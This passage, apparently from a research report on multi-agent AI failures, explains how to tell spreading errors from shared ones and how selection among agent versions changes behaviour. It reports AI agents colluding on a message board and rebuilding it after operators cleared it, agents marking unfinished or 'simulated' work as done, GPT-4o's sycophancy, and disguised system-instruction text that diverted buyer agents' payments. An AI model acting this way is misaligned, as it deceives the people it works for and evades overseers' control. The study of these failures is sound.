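The benchmark's colluders had instructions or a motive to collude against honest colleagues, whereas the OpenAI agents in the summer's incidents came across a message board and often saw joining it as helping their peers. A probe trained on the first kind of behaviour may not detect the second. Methods that look for a gap between colluders and honest agents also need honest agents for comparison, but at the height of the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in.

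All the agents in NARCBench ran on one model, Qwen3-32B. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so the methods would need changes to work on a group of agents running different models. Ordinary deployment logs don't store activations. A developer could record them for its own models, and so could a company that runs an open model on its own machines. The administrator of the German wiki could read the messages but couldn't record the activations.

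## Telling a spreading error from a shared one

Many agents can go wrong together without any agreement between them. Suppose 40 purchasing agents at one company order gloves at a price that the supplier withdrew last month. The orders would look the same whether the error was a cascade or a common-cause failure. In a cascade, the error spreads between agents. For example, one agent may have posted the old price in a shared note that the others relied on. In a common-cause failure, many agents make the same error independently because they share a model, a prompt or a data source. All 40 may have looked up the price in the same outdated catalogue.

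The company needs to know which it was. Correcting the first agent in time would have prevented the other 39 errors in a cascade, but only that agent's own error in a common-cause failure, which requires the company to replace the catalogue. Most of the evidence on telling the two apart comes from experiments and benchmark runs. The one case from live use, the stock-market crash of May 2010, involved trading programs that were not built on language models.

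### How far an error spreads

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Let R be the average number of later agents that take up an error directly from each agent that has it. One original error then leads to R further errors on average, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives 5 errors when R is 0.8 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a real cascade stops only when somebody corrects it or it runs out of agents.

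Individual cascades vary a lot around this average. If the number of agents that take up each error follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, then with R at 0.8 about 45% of original errors don't spread. The total number of errors in a cascade, counting the original, has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. An operator who followed up only a few errors might see none of them spread and wrongly conclude that the system is good at stopping errors from spreading.

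An analyst can estimate R from traces by drawing a graph of the wrong outputs, with an arrow from each one to every later wrong output that relied on it. If 20 of 100 wrong outputs are original errors and each of the other 80 has one source, the graph has 80 arrows, so R is about 80 / 100 = 0.8. The cascades need to have finished, since recent errors may still spread.

Missing arrows make the estimate of R too low. Suppose broken trace links hide a quarter of the 80 arrows. The 20 outputs that lost their arrows now look like original errors, so the estimate of R falls to 0.6 and the predicted size of a cascade falls from 5 to 2.5. Comparing this prediction with the graph doesn't expose the mistake, because the graph now shows 100 errors from 40 sources, which is also 2.5 each. If the true R were 1.2, losing a quarter of the arrows would lower the estimate to 0.9, and a cascade that keeps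 growing would look like one that dies out.

False arrows inflate R. Suppose the 40 glove buyers all used the outdated catalogue, and each buyer after the first also read the previous buyer's order. If the analyst draws an arrow wherever one agent read another's wrong output, the graph has 39 arrows for 40 errors and R appears to be 0.975. The true value is 0, since no agent relied on another's order.

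### A planted error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, developed a more detailed model for groups of language-model agents. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it to each of its readers with probability β. An agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

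where the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the error and kept it, and the second is the chance that it picked up the error from at least one other agent.

While few agents hold the error, it grows if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is the matrix of which agents read which, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the agents feed back into one another. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. The ratio βρ(A) / δ plays the same role as R, because an agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average and can pass it on in each round.

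This criterion is a poor guide for pipelines. For a one-way chain of agents, ρ(A) is 0, so by this criterion an error can't grow, but in the chain experiment the error reached 92% of the agents by passing from one to the next without multiplying. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

They fitted the model by giving one of five agents a random codeword and counting the agents whose output later contained it. No other agent would invent the same codeword by chance, so this design makes a common cause very unlikely. It shows how text spreads through a group, but not whether agents believe false claims. The model fitted well, but each fit used two adjustable parameters to match only four averages.

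In another experiment, researchers put a plausible error, an outdated notice about moving to a new data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tested six popular frameworks, with three or four agents in each group. In five frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did on average. Including a reviewer agent did not reliably stop the error.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, an error planted with the central agent reached the whole group, while one planted with a worker reached about 10% of it on average. In CrewAI the figures were 100% and 16%. A bare false claim seldom reached the final result, but the same claim presented as company policy or something similar did so in at least 85% of runs in every framework except CrewAI. An estimate of R based on one error may therefore be badly wrong for another.

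Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits messages into single claims and records where each came from and which other claims it supports or contradicts. They say it can process old logs too, which would supply the arrows needed to estimate R. But they tested it only as a live filter, and the small model that compares claims was right in 71% of test cases. The model rarely marked a claim as supported when it wasn't, so a graph built this way would probably have more missing arrows than false ones.

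### Agents that communicate are often alike

Sociologists face the same problem when friends behave alike. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, which is contagion. Both might jump because they love thrills, which is also why they became friends. This is an effect of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

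Shalizi and Thomas prove that no amount of observation can separate contagion from homophily if the trait behind the friendship is unrecorded. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills and, because Ian is his friend, that Ian does too. This makes a later jump by Ian more likely even if he never hears of Joey's. Knowing the order of events or what each friend did before doesn't remove the connection. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. The glove buyers, for example, share the outdated catalogue.

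Companies create the same pattern when they give one prompt to all the agents on a project and also let those agents exchange messages. Suppose that half of a company's agents have prompt 1, which leads 60% of them into an error, and the other half have prompt 2, which does so for 10%. Each agent corresponds with one other agent that has the same prompt, and no agent influences another. The agents' error rates would be:

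| Agents | If their correspondent was wrong | If their correspondent was right |
|---|---|---|
| All agents together | 53% | 25% |
| Prompt 1 only | 60% | 60% |
| Prompt 2 only | 10% | 10% |

An analyst without the prompts would see contact appear to double an agent's risk of the error. The effect disappears once the analyst accounts for the prompts. Shalizi and Thomas call it utopian to hope to measure every relevant trait in people, but a company can record an agent's model, prompt and tools. It is much harder to record what two models have in common from their training.

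A cascade can also look like the effect of a recorded trait. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who first chose at random and then copied their neighbours, most of whom shared their trait. The trait soon predicted people's choices although it had no effect on them, and the direction of the association later reversed. Similarly, an error that spreads through a team's messages can look as if the team's prompt caused it. Running agents in isolation with that prompt would show whether it did.

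One-way links can also suggest influence where there is none. If B reads A's output but A never reads B's, any influence must run from A to B, so a stronger statistical relationship in that direction seems to show influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with no influence at all, and the relationship was still stronger in the expected direction in about 77% of the runs, because the people named as friends differed systematically from those who named them. Coordinating agents, whose output many others read, also differ from their readers, so agent logs could show the same pattern without any influence.

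### How often models make the same mistake

Agents that share a model are likely to share its errors, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures this effect in agents that did not communicate. The researchers repeatedly asked small models for rough numerical estimates. After they subtracted each model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of two agents with the same model were unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But different models' average errors tended to go in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source of this correlation.

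This suggests a test for agents that do communicate. Suppose an operator runs the same job 100 times with ten agents, and 30% of all the outputs are wrong. If the agents err independently, one to five of them should be wrong in most runs, and all ten would be wrong in about six runs in a million. If the error spreads, all ten might be wrong in 30 runs and none in the other 70. The test fails if the shared cause is present in only some runs, such as when the catalogue was out of date on only some days.

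Models from different developers share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

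Later studies found similar patterns in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

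Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much such a correlation matters. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, both would accept the same 4.2%. With 0.26, their average across families, the overlap would be 3.3%. Choosing models from different families would remove only a small part of the shared error. In their data, doing so lowered the shared error from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

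Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group will all be wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each provider's family.

Agents also make the same arbitrary choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) called "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes matches like this to the agents' shared model and similar context. A few agents might have copied the name from the repository, but they had little time to do so because they all started together. A writing workshop is better evidence of a common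 cause, because agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission" without any guidance on the subject, and presumably could not see one another's titles.

Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in real use, where they will have different backgrounds and models. But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

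### Evidence that separates the two

Four kinds of evidence help to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure:

| Evidence | Expected in a cascade | Expected with a common cause | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | every agent but the first met the error before making it | some agents made it before any message could reach them | updates that reach agents in stages |
| Distinctive wrong details | agents repeat details that isolated agents almost never produce | isolated agents produce the same details | a document that all the agents read |
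| Explicit reliance | an agent cites a message, and its conclusion fails without it | agents cite the same outside source, or none | citing a message in support of a conclusion already reached |
| Random isolation | isolated agents rarely make the error | isolated agents make it just as often | shared files that still connect them |

Time order is most useful for ruling out a cascade. An agent that made the error before it had any contact with the others cannot have gotten it from them. An orderly spread is weaker evidence of a cascade, because a company that installs a faulty prompt on a few agents each day would produce the same pattern.

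When two agents make the same odd mistake, it suggests that one copied the other, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often agents would make the mistake alone. If 60% of isolated agents would choose the name "mvp-game-loop", a second agent's use of it has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, for copying. If two agents give the same long order number with the same two digits swapped, the ratio could be in the thousands, unless both read the incorrect number in the same document.

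Xie and colleagues provide a workable definition of explicit reliance, under which an agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or its conclusion would not hold without the claim. An analyst can check the second condition by removing the claim and replaying the step.

The clearest way to tell a spreading error from a shared one is to cut randomly chosen agents off from other agents' messages and compare error rates. Suppose 40% of connected agents make an error. If only 2% of isolated agents make it, messages cause nearly all of it. If 30% do, messages account for only ten percentage points and the rest has another source. At the usual threshold of two standard errors, telling 40% from 2% takes about eight agents in each group, and telling 40% from 30% takes about 180 in each. The operator also has to cut off shared files and caches. Isolated agents may make new errors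 because they lack information they need.

Blocking a particular claim is a narrower version of the same experiment. With the strictest version of Xie and colleagues' filter, the planted error stayed out of the final result in 94% of runs. When the filter detected false claims but did not block them, the error stayed out in 3% of runs, about the same as with no filter, so the messages must have been carrying it.

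### Ninety-five failed runs

In laboratory studies of cascades, researchers plant the first error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that arose on their own in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from public collections of benchmark tasks. A Claude model read each run in full and filled in a detailed form about the error. The researchers have not yet measured how well human annotators would agree with the model's answers.

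In most of these runs, the error entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and the failure was 67% of the run. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, mostly by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, usually because the new plan kept the false belief that had caused the trouble.

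These figures cover only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the contrary evidence and corrected the error, the run would probably have succeeded and wouldn't be in the sample. The study therefore can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Such evidence is still worth looking for when investigating a cascade, because it shows when the agents could first have stopped the error.

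In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so an investigator who stopped after finding one complete chain would often have missed part of the explanation.

Wang and colleagues also found a common-cause failure by accident, when they noticed that many runs of one system ended in the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrating agent, the run crashed, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found this crash in 26 of the system's 58 runs, and 25 of those 26 ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25, the collection's labels named an agent other than the orchestrator as the one at fault. Comparing the endings revealed the shared cause, whereas someone reading one run at a time might have looked for 21 separate mistakes.

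### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. A mutual-fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price, so it sold faster when others traded more. The E-mini's price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% in the next 23.

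Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) tested whether these traders had changed their behaviour, using records that few agent deployments could match. The records listed the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the second for every E-mini trade. A sequence number ordered the trades within each second, and a marker showed which side had accepted the other's waiting offer. The E-mini traded on only one platform, so no part of the chain was in another exchange's records.

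The records did not include the type of trader behind each account, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They identified intermediaries, which buy and sell all day but hold little, from their trading on the three days before the crash, so that nothing an account did during the crash could affect its label. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The same three days also served as a baseline for normal trading.

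While prices fell, the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices stayed almost the same, although the other intermediaries' pattern changed. A search for accounts behaving unusually would therefore have missed the high-frequency traders, even though their ordinary trading was part of how the fall developed. Together, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the lowest point.

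When the price had fallen far enough, the exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and soon began to recover. Such a short pause would do little to stop a fall caused by bad economic news, so the recovery is some evidence that falling prices were causing more selling. But this happened only once, and low prices might have attracted buyers even without the pause.

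Even these records don't fully separate a cascade from a common cause. Every trader sees the price and every trade can change it, so a fall in price both reflects earlier sales and gives all later traders the same signal. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from the way holdings and prices moved together. Their 2014 draft had concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Other researchers probably can't check either version, because the account records are confidential.

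The data also leave out orders that traders placed but never completed, and they cover only one contract. Within 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. To follow the fall into those securities, the researchers would have needed account-level records from the markets that trade them.

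## Signs of selection among agent versions

A fault can become more common because people use the faulty agents more, even if no agent changes or passes the fault to another. Suppose a company runs two coding agents, and one of them more often reports unfinished tasks as finished. If staff use that agent more because it seems to get more done, false reports will become more common across the company.

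The clearest case of selection in live use is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which is a chatbot rather than an agent. Several large usage logs also come from live use, but they don't record how the models behaved. The remaining evidence comes from training experiments, a simulated market, a public voting site and a public collection of models.

### What selection requires

An agent variant is a version of an agent with its own combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. Selection for a trait requires three conditions, and an analyst would look for each in a different log field.

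| Condition | Fields that show it | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: variants differ in the trait | version identifier, and the trait's rate in each version | the identifier covers the model but not the prompt or tools |
| Different use: variants with more of the trait gain or lose use | requests, users and retention by version | the reason for the change |
| Inheritance: later variants resemble the ones they came from | parent of each prompt, skill or set of weights | copying by hand leaves no link |

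A skill is a file of reusable instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task. For a variant that stays in use, inheritance means only that it behaves the same next month as it does now.

Version identifiers vary in precision. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists the 23 model versions it studied. The name `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` includes a date, while `gpt-5.6-sol` doesn't. For models the researchers ran themselves, the paper gives a revision hash, which identifies one exact set of files. None of these identifies a whole agent, because its operator can rewrite the prompt without changing the model. Storing a hash of the prompt and tool list with each trace would show when either one changed.

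Usage is the easiest condition to document. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a log of 6.12 billion requests from a commercial platform that runs models for its customers, covering 314,970 users and 9,174 models over the year to April 2026. Each record has the model, an anonymous user ID, the times and the amount of text, so an analyst can track each model's use and see which users returned. The listed fields include no prompts or replies, no measure of behaviour, and no link from a customized model to the model it came from. The log can therefore show differences in use between models, but not whether the models differ in a trait or whether that trait is inherited.

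It also shows that growth is easy to misread. Total requests rose until autumn 2025 and then fell, so a model could lose requests while gaining share. Most models, including many popular ones, got most of their requests from relatively few users. A model's rise may therefore come from one large customer's decision, so an analyst should count users as well as requests.

### The Price equation

To separate selection from changes within variants, an analyst can use an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let z be the rate of the trait in a variant, and let w be the factor by which the variant's use grows. Then the change in the average rate is

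Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where z̄ and w̄ are averages over all variants, weighted by their use at the start, and Δz is the change in a variant's own rate. The first term is positive if use shifted towards variants with more of the trait. The second is the part due to variants that changed.

Suppose the company uses its two coding agents equally at first. One hides unfinished work in 10% of tasks and the other in 30%, so the average is 20%. Over the next quarter, use of the second agent grows by 50% while use of the first holds steady. The second now does 60% of the work, and the average rises to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

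In the equation, w̄ is (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

(1 × 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.30) / 2 − 1.25 × 0.20 = 0.025

Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.02, which is the whole rise of two percentage points. The second term is zero because neither agent changed.

A chart of the company's average would look the same if use had stayed equal and both agents had become two points worse. In that case the company should repair the agents. In the first case, neither agent changed, so there is no change in them to repair.

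The two terms can also offset each other. If the developer had cut the second agent's rate from 30% to 25% during the same quarter, the first term would still be +2 points, but the second would be −3. The average would fall to 19%, and a manager who saw only the average might not notice that staff were moving to the worse agent.

The split depends on which agents are logged as separate variants. If both agents appear under the name "coding assistant", the log has one variant whose rate rose from 20% to 22%, and all of the selection between them looks like change within that variant. New arrivals need separate treatment because the equation assumes that everything in the later period came from something in the earlier one. If an agent from a new supplier took 10% of the work and hid unfinished tasks 50% of the time, its arrival would raise the average by 2.8 points, to 24.8%.

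The equation is an identity, so it holds no matter why the second agent grew. A positive first term doesn't mean that anyone wanted the trait. For example, if the second agent also has a longer name, the equation will show selection for long names.

### Other reasons for the same growth

At least six other explanations can produce growth, or a change in the average, that looks like selection for a trait or hides it.

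| Explanation | What the log would show | Record that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings or routing | use jumps when an operator changes a setting | history of defaults and routing rules |
| Price cut | use rises from the date of the cut | price history |
| Forced retirement | the old variant disappears and its successor takes over | provider's shutdown dates |
| Silent update | the trait's rate changes under the same name | regular runs of a fixed set of test tasks |
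| Trait carried along by another | the trait rises together with something users want | variants that have one without the other |
| Discarded variants that nobody logged | only the survivor | a register of every variant tested |

Forced retirement is common and can move nearly all of a model's users. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. Kim estimates that 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date, and that the median move came 39 days after it. Of the moves that named a destination, only 8% went to a different provider, and the rest typically went to the successor the original provider recommended. Only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned an evaluation or test suite.

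A successor would therefore inherit most of these applications whatever its traits. If it hid unfinished work more often than the old model, the first term of the Price equation would be positive, even though few of the developers seem to have compared the two models.

A sudden switch away from a model at its shutdown date is good evidence of forced retirement. In the week after each of three Claude retirements, Kim found 25 times the usual weekly number of fixes. But a gradual switch doesn't rule out forced retirement. Developers switched away from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at a steady rate of 23 to 29 changes a week from February through July 2026, with no jump after its shutdown on 1 June.

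Old versions often stay in use where they remain available. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found several versions of the same models in use side by side. Customers may prefer the old version, or they may not want to retest their software with a new one. The study notes that a single snapshot can't show which explanation is right, and that doing so would take data on groups of users followed over time as new versions come out.

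Those groups need to be comparable. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens from the platform OpenRouter, found that some early groups of users stayed far longer than later ones. A variant with many early users may therefore have high retention for reasons unrelated to the trait under study.

Silent updates are hard to see from outside because the model's name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a log that records only the model's name, all of these versions would appear as one variant.

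### Assigning variants at random

Assigning variants at random is the best way to separate users' preferences from most of these explanations. The company could randomly give each employee one of the two coding agents, keep both versions fixed and at the same price, and let everyone switch after a month. Defaults, price cuts and retirements would then affect both groups equally.

If 90% of each group keep the agent they started with, the starting choice matters much more than any preference. If 95% keep the second agent and only 75% keep the first, staff prefer the second. About 25 people in each group would be enough to distinguish 95% from 75% at the usual threshold of two standard errors.

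Even with this result, staff may prefer the second agent because it is faster, perhaps because it skips the last checks, and not because it hides unfinished work. The company could separate the two explanations by testing four variants: fast and honest, fast and hiding, slow and honest, slow and hiding. It could make an agent slower by adding a delay, and more honest by adding a program that lists unfinished items. If staff keep both fast variants equally often, the hiding persists only because it comes with speed, and staff would probably switch to a faster honest agent. If they keep the hiding variants at either speed, they are drawn to the false reports themselves, and the company would have to change what staff can see before they choose.

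### Selection in training

Developers also select during training, but among a model's outputs rather than finished agents. The model produces several answers, and the developers score them and adjust the model to produce more answers like the best. Training logs record this process, but a deployment log covers only the resulting version.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training language models on an audience's choices. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two texts at a time. They then trained each model on the texts the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

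Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. These are the rates before and after training with the second method:

| Share of texts with | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
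| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. The abstract also pairs some gains and harms that didn't occur together. It lists a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the study's tables show that the two figures come from different training methods.

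It is less clear that the audience's choices caused the rise in misrepresentation. Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.5% of contests against the untrained model, so training had hardly made them more persuasive, yet misrepresentation still went up. Further training on a model's own text might make it more careless regardless of which texts the researchers keep. The main comparison, between trained and untrained models, can't separate these explanations, but training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help. When El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases. This is evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but not that the false claims appealed to them.

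OpenAI saw something similar with real users after it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

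The update then went through a second round of selection. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI had good evidence of how much users liked each version (w in the Price equation) but did not measure the trait itself, sycophancy (z). If the A/B test had also measured sycophancy, it could have shown that the more popular version was also the more sycophantic one. To show that users liked that version because it was sycophantic, OpenAI would have needed a version with the other improvements but without the sycophancy.

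OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous model on Monday. So within a week, users had talked to at least three variants under the name GPT-4o, two of which differed only in their system prompt.

### Variants that disappear before release

Developers often test many versions and release one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers found 27 private variants that Meta had tested there in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could test variants privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

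If voters like flattery, the released variant may be the most flattering of the 27. An outsider would see only that variant, as if the developer had trained no others. With a single variant in the data, the first term of the Price equation is zero, so the calculation shows no selection.

The winner may also have been lucky. If 27 identical variants are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, as the site is now called, correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that can choose which noisy score to publish still benefits from the noise.

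The size of the benefit from testing many variants is disputed. The researchers report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. New votes correct for luck, which isn't a property of the model, but not for flattery, because a model that won by flattering voters will keep doing so.

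Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks a tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. This corrects for lucky scores during testing, but outsiders still have no list of the variants the developer discarded.

The site's own choices also affected the data. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list of retired models had only 47. A model may therefore disappear from the data because the organisers stopped entering it in contests rather than because of how people voted. Under the 2026 policy, the site promises to publish a list of all models retired from the contests.

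### Inheritance on Hugging Face

Records of ancestry are rare for closed models but common for open ones. On Hugging Face, a developer who adapts a model can tag it with the name of the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models and compared the descriptions of related models.

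Models with the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent, so different developers must have been making similar changes. Random changes would have made siblings less alike than parent and child, because each model would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and 84% of these changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The parent's documentation was typically about twice as long as the child's.

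Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the market or the developer community explain these trends. They may be right, but a difference between parent and child belongs in the second term of the Price equation. To estimate the first term, an analyst would need to check whether models with permissive licences attract more downloads or have more descendants than other models. The data include both counts, but the main analysis doesn't link them to these traits.

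Part of the trend in documentation probably comes from default settings. About 30% of adapted models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which the researchers attribute to the software that developers use to adapt models. Short documentation can therefore spread even if nobody prefers it.

These traits are also labels and documents rather than behaviour. Someone would have to run the parent and child on the same tasks to learn whether the child inherits a tendency to hide unfinished work.

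### Selection among running agents

Agents can also favour some agents over others while they run, such as when a buying agent chooses a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models acted for customers and for businesses (restaurants or contractors). The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, while third proposals usually had almost no chance. The researchers describe the advantage as 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller in some cases. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, for example, first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

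This is a large difference in success, but not yet selection over time, because the agents in this static market didn't learn and nobody replaced the slow sellers with copies of the fast ones. In a live market, owners might well do that. Speed would then spread, along with whatever made the agents fast, such as not checking the stock before making an offer. The log would show a rise in orders that sellers couldn't fill, even though no buyer wanted such orders.

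A marketplace could test whether fast sellers win more often because of their speed by holding proposals until several have arrived and then showing them in random order. If slow sellers then win as often as fast ones with similar offers, speed explained the difference. The advantage would shrink if every seller became fast, so results from a market with few fast sellers may not hold once more sellers are fast.

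Which sellers gain depends partly on which model the buyers' agents use. In another test, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses manipulative descriptions, such as invented awards or text disguised as system instructions. When the buyers were GPT-4o or two smaller open models, the disguised instructions often diverted all payments to the manipulative business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. To explain why a dishonest seller is growing, an analyst therefore needs to know the versions of both the buyers' and the seller's agents.

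Anderson proposes a different kind of selection among running agents. If operators shut down groups of rogue agents, the surviving groups will tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden, and therefore, Anderson argues, the most ambitious. Anderson cites OpenAI's agents, which re-established their message board after the company cleared it.

This is a hypothesis, and one incident is weak support for it. The agents that rebuilt the board ran under similar conditions and often faced tasks they couldn't solve. Any group of them might have done the same, in which case clearing the board didn't favour one kind of group over another. The survival of a persistent group also affects later agents only if something passes the trait on, which training or notes that new agents read could do. Anderson expects accounts of the incident to end up in training data, but doesn't expect a large effect.

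Researchers could test the idea with many separate groups of agents in a sealed environment. Suppose they clear every group's message board and 40% of the groups rebuild it. They then clear the rebuilt boards. If 40% of those groups rebuild again, there is no sign that the first clearing selected for persistence. If 80% do, the groups that rebuilt the first time are more persistent, either because they were from the start or because they learned from the first clearing. The researchers could test whether the trait can be inherited by giving those groups' notes to new agents and checking whether they rebuild more often than agents without the notes.

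## How accurately people and models read agent traces

To apply the Price equation, someone has to read traces and measure how often each agent hides unfinished work. Many signatures of the other failures also depend on a reader's judgement. A company with thousands of runs a day would need a language model to do most of the reading. The evidence on how well this works comes from benchmark runs and one large investigation of an evaluation, not from live deployment.

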